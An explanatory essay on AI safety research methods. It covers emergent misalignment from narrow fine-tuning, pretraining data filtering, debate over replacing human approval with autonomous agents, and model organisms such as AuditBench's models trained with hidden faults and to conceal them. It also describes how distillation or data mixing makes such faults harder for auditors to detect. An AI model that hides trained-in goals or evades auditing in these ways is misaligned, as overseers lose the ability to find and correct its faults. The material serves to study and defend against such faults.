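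In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) investigated why narrow fine-tuning damages a model's alignment much more on some questions than on others. Using only the model's activations on the test questions before fine-tuning, they could predict how well aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards. Fine-tuning also tended to shift the activations for the test questions in a similar direction to those for the training examples, and the more the two sets of activations overlapped, the more similar the shifts were. This fits the idea that harm spreads to questions the model already represents in a similar way to its training examples, but the evidence is a correlation and doesn't establish the cause.

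A model might still be able to learn the narrow task equally well without the broader harm. Zhang and colleagues looked for this by varying how the learning rate rose and fell during training. They found no strong case in which a model fitted the training examples as well and behaved clearly better elsewhere. They used only one narrow training set, so other methods may still succeed.

All this evidence comes from giving narrow training to a model with broad abilities. A chess program trained from scratch can't give harmful medical advice, because it can't give advice at all. The experiments also used deliberately bad examples, which most hospitals and shops would try to avoid. A company could still include some by accident, for instance by training a sales assistant on conversations in which staff misled customers. It should therefore test the finished model on subjects unrelated to sales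 as well.

### Leaving dangerous material out of training

A developer can also try to narrow a general model's abilities. Removing an ability after training is difficult because skills are often tangled together, as Michaud and colleagues found when they pruned small networks. The developer can instead leave dangerous material out of the pretraining data. Such filtering is one of the four safeguards that Villalobos and Atanasov counted in biological models.

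Filtering dangerous material out of a large collection of text also removes harmless documents. Suppose 100,000 of a developer's billion documents contain dangerous technical material. A filter that catches 95% of these leaves 5,000. If it also wrongly removes 1% of the harmless documents, the developer loses about 10 million of them, or about 105 for every dangerous one removed. Losing 1% of the data may hardly affect the model's general ability. But the mistakes probably won't be spread evenly. A filter for dangerous biology will tend to remove ordinary biology, so the model may become less useful to scientists who study diseases.

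The documents that the filter misses could preserve much of the ability it is meant to remove. In Dalla Riva's experiment with Lisp code, keeping the brackets in only a tenth of the training data produced more than half of the full effect. This suggests that removing 90% of some material can leave much more than 10% of the ability, though large models and dangerous knowledge may behave differently. A model might also infer some of the missing information from harmless sources, as a chemist can work out a reaction that isn't in the textbook.

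Filtering has an advantage over training a model to refuse. A model that refuses may still have the knowledge, and a clever prompt or some fine-tuning may bring it out. If the model never acquired the knowledge, a prompt can recover much less. However, a user can still supply the missing material in the prompt or through a search tool, and someone who has downloaded the model can train it on that material for far less than pretraining costs. Filtering therefore works best together with controls on access, especially for the most capable models.

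A developer who finds a gap in the filter after pretraining may also have to repeat the pretraining, which is expensive. Filtering doesn't limit what an agent is allowed to do, so a model that knows no dangerous biology could still delete a company's files.

### Does competition favour agents?

Even if tools are safer, companies may not keep them as tools. Branwen argues that agents will outcompete tools because they are more useful and learn better.

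The first reason is mainly about speed. If a person must approve every action, the person soon becomes the slowest part of the process. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the gain from speeding up everything else:

speed-up = 1 ÷ (h + (1 − h) ÷ s)

If a person takes half the time in a process and the AI that does the rest becomes 100 times faster, the whole process becomes only 1.98 times as fast. However fast the AI becomes, the process can't become more than twice as fast while the person's part takes the same time. A company can therefore gain more speed by removing the person, and this may be worthwhile for it even if the AI then makes somewhat more mistakes.

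People may also stop contributing much to the results. In "advanced chess", where humans play with the help of chess programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later they chose among moves that several programs suggested. By about 2007, according to Branwen, human errors decided more and more games, including clicks on the wrong square. He expects something similar wherever people supervise a system that is better than they are, with people losing practice, trusting the system more and checking it less.

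Branwen's second reason is that a system learns more efficiently if it can choose which examples to study, how long to work on a problem, which tools to use and which experiment to run next. Active learning is a simple case. Branwen adds a short proof that an agent can always do at least as well as a tool, because it can act when acting helps and otherwise do nothing. He acknowledges that this assumes the agent has enough data to learn when not to act.

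This second argument is a weaker case for giving AI systems broad permission. Many of the choices on Branwen's list happen inside a computation or a training run. A network that chooses which part of a picture to examine, or which example to learn from next, doesn't need permission to send an email or spend money. Some choices, such as running a laboratory experiment, affect the world, but a company can approve those one at a time.

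Drexler accepts much of the argument about speed and expects machines to take over decisions that people are too slow to make, such as launching a defensive missile or trading shares. He thinks major strategic decisions are different, because there is more time to make them and mistakes are more serious. If a system can make an excellent decision, it can also offer several excellent options, and a person can choose one quickly. A strategy that people approved in advance can still include very fast responses, as plans for nuclear war do. Drexler concludes that leaders will want to keep their authority and won't lose much by doing so.

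This depends on leaders understanding the options they receive. Branwen points out that a summary may leave out the drawback that matters most to people, or make a bad plan look attractive. Drexler proposes using other systems to look for such faults, which again works only if they don't share the first system's blind spots.

Market evidence so far supports Branwen on autonomy. According to *Aren't AIs just tools?*, AI companies are building agents because their users want them and it makes business sense. Drexler was right that people would buy AI for particular services, but he expected many different systems to provide them, and a single language model now translates, summarises and writes programs. Specialised models can also be autonomous. Cursor trained Composer 2 mainly for programming, and customers use it as an agent that edits files and runs commands.

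Companies can, however, require human approval only for the steps that could do lasting damage, such as deleting data or publishing the program. Suppose a programming agent takes 1,000 steps of six seconds each, and a person needs a minute to approve a step. Approving every step turns a 100-minute job into one of 1,100 minutes. If only 20 steps could do lasting damage, approving just those brings the total to 120 minutes, and a competitor that removes the person saves only 20 minutes. Safety then depends on the software that sorts the steps, because nobody will check a dangerous step that it has labelled routine.

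## What can small, narrowly trained models tell researchers about large general ones?

Llama-3.3-70B, the model that became misaligned after training on risky financial data, is open, so anyone can download it and repeat the experiment. Very few people could train a frontier model to find out whether it becomes misaligned too. Much research on safety, and on how best to train models, therefore uses small or narrowly fine-tuned models, and its value depends on how far the results apply to frontier models.

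### What researchers can afford

According to *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026), companies produced nearly 90% of notable AI models in 2024, and Epoch AI identified none from universities. In a survey that year, a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs at a time, and 85% of respondents had no budget for cloud computing. Even if those four GPUs were H100s, they would take about 7,000 years to supply the 246 million chip hours that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4.

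*More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) examined the GPUs reported in language-processing papers. Computing capacity has grown mainly because researchers adopted newer chips and medium-sized groups of them, while very large clusters remain unusual. Papers with industry involvement had a higher median capacity. The share of papers that give both the type and number of GPUs rose from about 15% to 49%, so these comparisons still leave out much of the field.

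Fine-tuning a large model costs much less than training one from scratch. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) used LoRA to train hidden faults into Llama 3.3 70B, and trained some of the resulting models on 6,000 conversations each. If a conversation averages 1,000 tokens, one such model takes 4 × 70×10⁹ × 6×10⁶ = 1.7×10¹⁸ FLOP, about 300 million times less than training Grok 4. Four H100s could hold the model in memory and finish in under half an hour, for about $3 at $2 per chip hour. Having a commercial model write the conversations would add $90 at $15 per million tokens.

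Testing the models costs more. Sheshadri and colleagues had an AI investigator examine each of 56 models 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. At 25,000 tokens per examination, it wrote about 291 million tokens, which would cost around $1,500 at $5 per million, not counting the text it read. Salaries probably cost far more. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) reports a survey in which the median project had four contributors and took about four months. If all four worked full time at $5,000 a month, they would earn $80,000 in total.

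### How to build a model organism

The AuditBench models are model organisms, meaning researchers trained them to have a known fault. The term comes from biology, where scientists study fruit flies or mice partly to learn about other species.

Researchers first choose a fault to train into a model. Sheshadri and colleagues chose 14, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country. They made training data in two ways. For some models, they generated 3,000 conversations in which an assistant shows the fault and mixed in 3,000 ordinary ones. For others, they generated 40,000 documents about a fictional AI called PRISM-4, describing tests in which it had shown the fault. After fine-tuning on these documents, Llama showed the fault when its prompt identified it as PRISM-4.

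Many of the models disclosed their fault when asked. A model that was really hiding a fault might not, so the researchers trained these models further not to reveal theirs. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its fault. Because the researchers knew each fault, they could measure how often one of the guesses was right.

With ordinary conversation alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of attempts. The best tool, which used another model to write many openings for the faulty model to continue, raised the success rate to 58.0%. Tools that read the model's activations helped with some models, but pushing the activations towards honesty lowered the success rate to 22.3%. With the best tool, the investigator succeeded in 86.6% of attempts on models trained on documents and given the simpler form of secrecy training, but the tool helped much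 less with models trained on conversations.

Researchers can test repairs the same way, by measuring the fault before and after. They did this when they tried to correct the financially trained Llama by steering its activations.

### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

The main doubt about model organisms is that narrow fine-tuning may make a fault unrealistically easy to find. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, tested this on 33 organisms built from seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They ran each model before and after fine-tuning on the same 10,000 pieces of ordinary web text. At each of the first five tokens, they calculated

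difference = average of (activations after fine-tuning − activations before),

using the middle layer of the network. The web text had nothing to do with the fault, so one might expect the average difference to contain little information about it.

The difference was often easy to interpret. The researchers used one method to translate it into words and another to add it to the model's activations while the model wrote. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the words included "stocks", "options" and "investments". When they asked this model for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist and added the difference, it wrote about high-growth stocks instead.

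An investigator based on GPT-5 used these results to identify the broad subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of the organisms, asking at most five questions. Without the results, it identified the subject for 39%, even with 50 questions. It did worse on details, scoring at least four out of five for 30% of the organisms, compared with 1% without the activation differences.

Minder and colleagues attribute the traces to overfitting. If all 40,000 training documents are about baking cakes, a model can lower its loss by always predicting text about cakes. To test this, they replaced the part of the activations along the average difference with its value from the original model. The fine-tuned models then got worse at predicting their training documents. Two of the three models also got better at predicting ordinary web text, which fits the explanation. The result for the third was unclear because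 almost any replacement disrupted the model.

Training a model to be a general chat assistant left little or no trace, and more realistic training for one domain left weaker traces. A tool that finds a fault in a narrowly trained model may therefore miss a similar fault that a frontier model acquired during broad training.

Minder and colleagues tried to reduce the traces by mixing ordinary web text into the fine-tuning data. Adding one ordinary document for every ten about the false facts reduced the traces considerably. With equal numbers of each, the investigator's average grade never rose above two out of five. But mixing also weakened the fault in some models, particularly a small Llama, which learned the false facts less well. Minder and colleagues recommend adding as much unrelated data as possible without losing the fault.

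### Attempts to build better organisms

Later work found the remedy less reliable. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 model organisms with harmless faults, such as mentioning submarines whenever a conversation turned to the military. They used seven training methods and two base models with about a billion parameters. They adjusted the training so that versions of the same fault appeared about equally often, because a version that appeared more often might be easier to detect for that reason alone.

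One of their detection tools was an activation oracle, a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words. Mixing in an equal amount of unrelated data made the fault harder for the oracle to find in two of eight comparisons, easier in two, and about as hard in the other four. Minder and colleagues kept the amount of fault data fixed, so part of the improvement they saw may have come from weaker faults. The two teams also used partly different tools, so these results can't fully settle the disagreement.

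Distillation made faults much harder to find. Szablewski and colleagues used their organisms as teachers for 96 students, each built from the other base model. The oracle identified the fault in 41.1% of its attempts on trained organisms, but in 16.3% on students of the same architecture that showed the fault about as often. The researchers suggest this is because a student learns from the teacher's normal style of answer, whereas the original organism learned from artificial-looking documents or conversations.

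The researchers also tried to imitate how a fault might arise by accident. They altered part of the data from a stage of the base model's original training, then repeated that stage. The resulting model organisms were among the hardest to interpret, but the method takes a lot of compute and requires the original data to be public. Distillation from suitable teachers took much less compute and produced organisms that were at least as hard to interpret.

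Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, propose checking more than whether the fault is present. An organism should also keep the original model's knowledge and conversational ability, and its reasoning and activations should look normal on unrelated questions. They recommend direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely relative to the other. They then move the trained parameters part of the way back to the original:

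new parameter = (1 − q) × original + q × trained

If a parameter was 2.0 before training and 3.0 after, a q of 0.8 gives 2.8. In one model organism with a bias about patients' ages, the bias stayed about as strong down to a q of 0.8 but became too weak at 0.6. As q fell, the organism's medical accuracy recovered from 82% to 97% of the original model's.

Wang, Bau and Wallace advise against mixing in chat data unless there is a particular reason to. In all six of their comparisons, mixing made the model organism's reasoning easier to tell apart from the original model's, for example by adding bullet points. Their medical organisms had almost no readable traces to begin with, so there was little for mixing to remove.

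More realistic model organisms aren't always harder to investigate. Wang, Bau and Wallace found that one activation-reading tool recovered more about the fault from race-biased organisms with higher medical accuracy, but less from gender-biased organisms with better conversational ability. Damage to an organism's other abilities can therefore hide a fault as well as expose it. These results don't support treating model organisms as easy tests, where any tool that fails on them must also fail on real models.

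Researchers also disagree about how damaged existing model organisms are. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* reports that many follow instructions less well than the models they came from. Of 18,584 texts written by smaller AuditBench models built from Qwen, 15.2% mentioned PRISM-4 or its fictional developer, though the system prompt mentioned neither. In a sample of these texts, 41% of the mentions were unrelated to the subject, which suggests that about 6% of all the texts contained an irrelevant mention.

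One of the AuditBench researchers replied that they had trained the Qwen models without reasoning, which probably explained some of the failures, and that their main results came from Llama. Another commenter argued that some losses were to be expected, since a model trained to flatter people or write poetically will follow some instructions less exactly. Arcadia Alignment accepts that the right model organism depends on the purpose. An extreme fault is useful for testing whether a repair works in a bad case, but a natural one is better for studying how faults arise.

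### Mechanisms in small networks

Researchers who want to understand how neural networks work often train a tiny one on an invented task. The network trains quickly, and the researchers know exactly which skills the task requires. They can therefore check an explanation of the network against those skills, which is rarely possible with a commercial language model.

Michaud and colleagues found that some neurons mattered to more than one bit task, even when the tasks were unrelated. Individual neurons in larger networks also respond to many unrelated inputs. A possible explanation is superposition, in which a layer represents more concepts than it has neurons by making each concept a pattern across many neurons. A layer with 1,000 neurons could represent 5,000 concepts this way. Studies using sparse autoencoders, networks that separate activations into simpler patterns, have found that most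 of these patterns involve many dimensions. This supports the general idea that skills are spread out, but it doesn't show that large models store any particular skill the way small ones do. It is also unclear how far large models build hard skills out of simpler ones, as the bit-task networks seemed to.

Research on small networks also suggests why a large model's loss can fall smoothly while individual skills appear suddenly. In the theory of Nam and colleagues, rarer skills take proportionally longer to learn. With five skills whose frequencies follow the pattern in their main experiment, the second most common takes about 3 times as long to learn as the most common, and the fifth about 13 times as long. Each skill appears abruptly, but the average over thousands of skills would improve gradually. The theory's predictions of timing held fairly well in a simple network and also held in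 a small transformer. The idea that language models learn in the same way is still a conjecture, partly because nobody can list their skills and count how often each occurs in the data.

### Predicting large training runs

Developers use small models to plan large ones because they can't afford to train a frontier model twice to compare two options. Pretraining loss is the easiest result to predict. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) cites a case in which developers accurately predicted the performance of a 67-billion-parameter model from models trained with a thousandth of the compute. Such predictions can fail if the mixture of training data changes.

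Choosing that mixture is harder, and small runs can give the wrong answer if researchers use a poor learning rate. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared 23 versions of pretraining data in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* When they trained a 125-million-parameter model at a common learning rate, its rankings disagreed badly with those from a 1-billion-parameter model whose settings they had tuned for each dataset. With a learning rate at least 30 times smaller, the rank correlation rose above 0.95.

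They explain this by looking at a single training step. If η is the learning rate, then

change in loss ≈ −η × g + ½ × η² × c

where g measures how well the step's direction suits the test data, and c measures how quickly the benefit fades as the step gets longer. Suppose dataset A has a g of 1.0 and a c of 4, and dataset B has a g of 0.8 and a c of 1. With η at 0.01, A lowers the loss by 0.0098 and B by 0.0080. With η at 0.3, A lowers it by 0.12 and B by 0.195, so the ranking reverses. A very small learning rate makes the second term negligible. It trains a worse model, but the ranking seems to be a better guide to what each dataset can achieve after tuning.

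A test model can be too small to be useful. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) found that changes in training data affected large models and models up to 175 times smaller in similar ways, but that models 370 times smaller predicted the effects poorly. How researchers measure a small model's performance also matters. *DataDecide* (2025) found that the probability a small model gives to the correct answer is usually at least as useful for choosing training data as the share of questions it answers correctly. Suppose better data raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.1 to 0.3, while a wrong answer stays at 0.5. The model still gets the question wrong, so its accuracy doesn't change, but the higher probability shows that the data helped.

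Skills that appear only above a certain size are much harder to study with small models. König and colleagues point out that if no small model can do a task at all, experiments on small models can't show what affects the skill. A smooth loss curve doesn't solve the problem, because it doesn't indicate which new skills will come with the next fall in loss.

Researchers can also keep the large model and replace a step that needs a lot of compute with one that needs less. For instance, to study whether a model reveals private data from its pretraining, they often fine-tune it on such data instead of pretraining a model on it. Fine-tuning usually repeats the same examples several times, whereas a model may see an example only once in pretraining and later forget it. According to König and colleagues, these experiments therefore tend to overestimate how much private data a model will reveal.

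A researcher with no chips can compare published models, but those differ in many ways at once. For example, newer models often reach a given score with less compute, which might be due to a better architecture or to training data that more closely resembles the test.

### When a small study is good evidence

A researcher can train 20 small models, change one thing at a time and repeat the result, which is impossible with frontier models. This can give good evidence about what caused an effect in the small models.

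Researchers can learn much about a large model from a small one only if the behaviour already occurs in the small model and its training resembles the large model's in the respects that matter. A study of faults that arise in broad training shouldn't rely only on narrow fine-tuning. The result should also hold across several sizes, base models and training methods. If a detection tool works on 45 of 50 model organisms built in the same way, that is good evidence that it works on organisms built that way, but it could still fail on a model that acquired the same fault through distillation.

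The amount of evidence needed depends on the claim. One small model is enough to show that narrow training can cause broad misalignment, but researchers need more evidence to estimate how often this happens in frontier models or to tell whether a particular repair will work in them.

König and colleagues stress that small models alone can't show that a pattern continues at larger scale. Researchers therefore need to test their predictions on a bigger model. A university team might find an effect in models with 1 and 8 billion parameters, predict its size in an open 70-billion-parameter model, and then fine-tune that model to test the prediction. If the prediction fails, the team has little reason to trust it for a frontier model. Even if it succeeds, a company with a larger model still has to run the final test.
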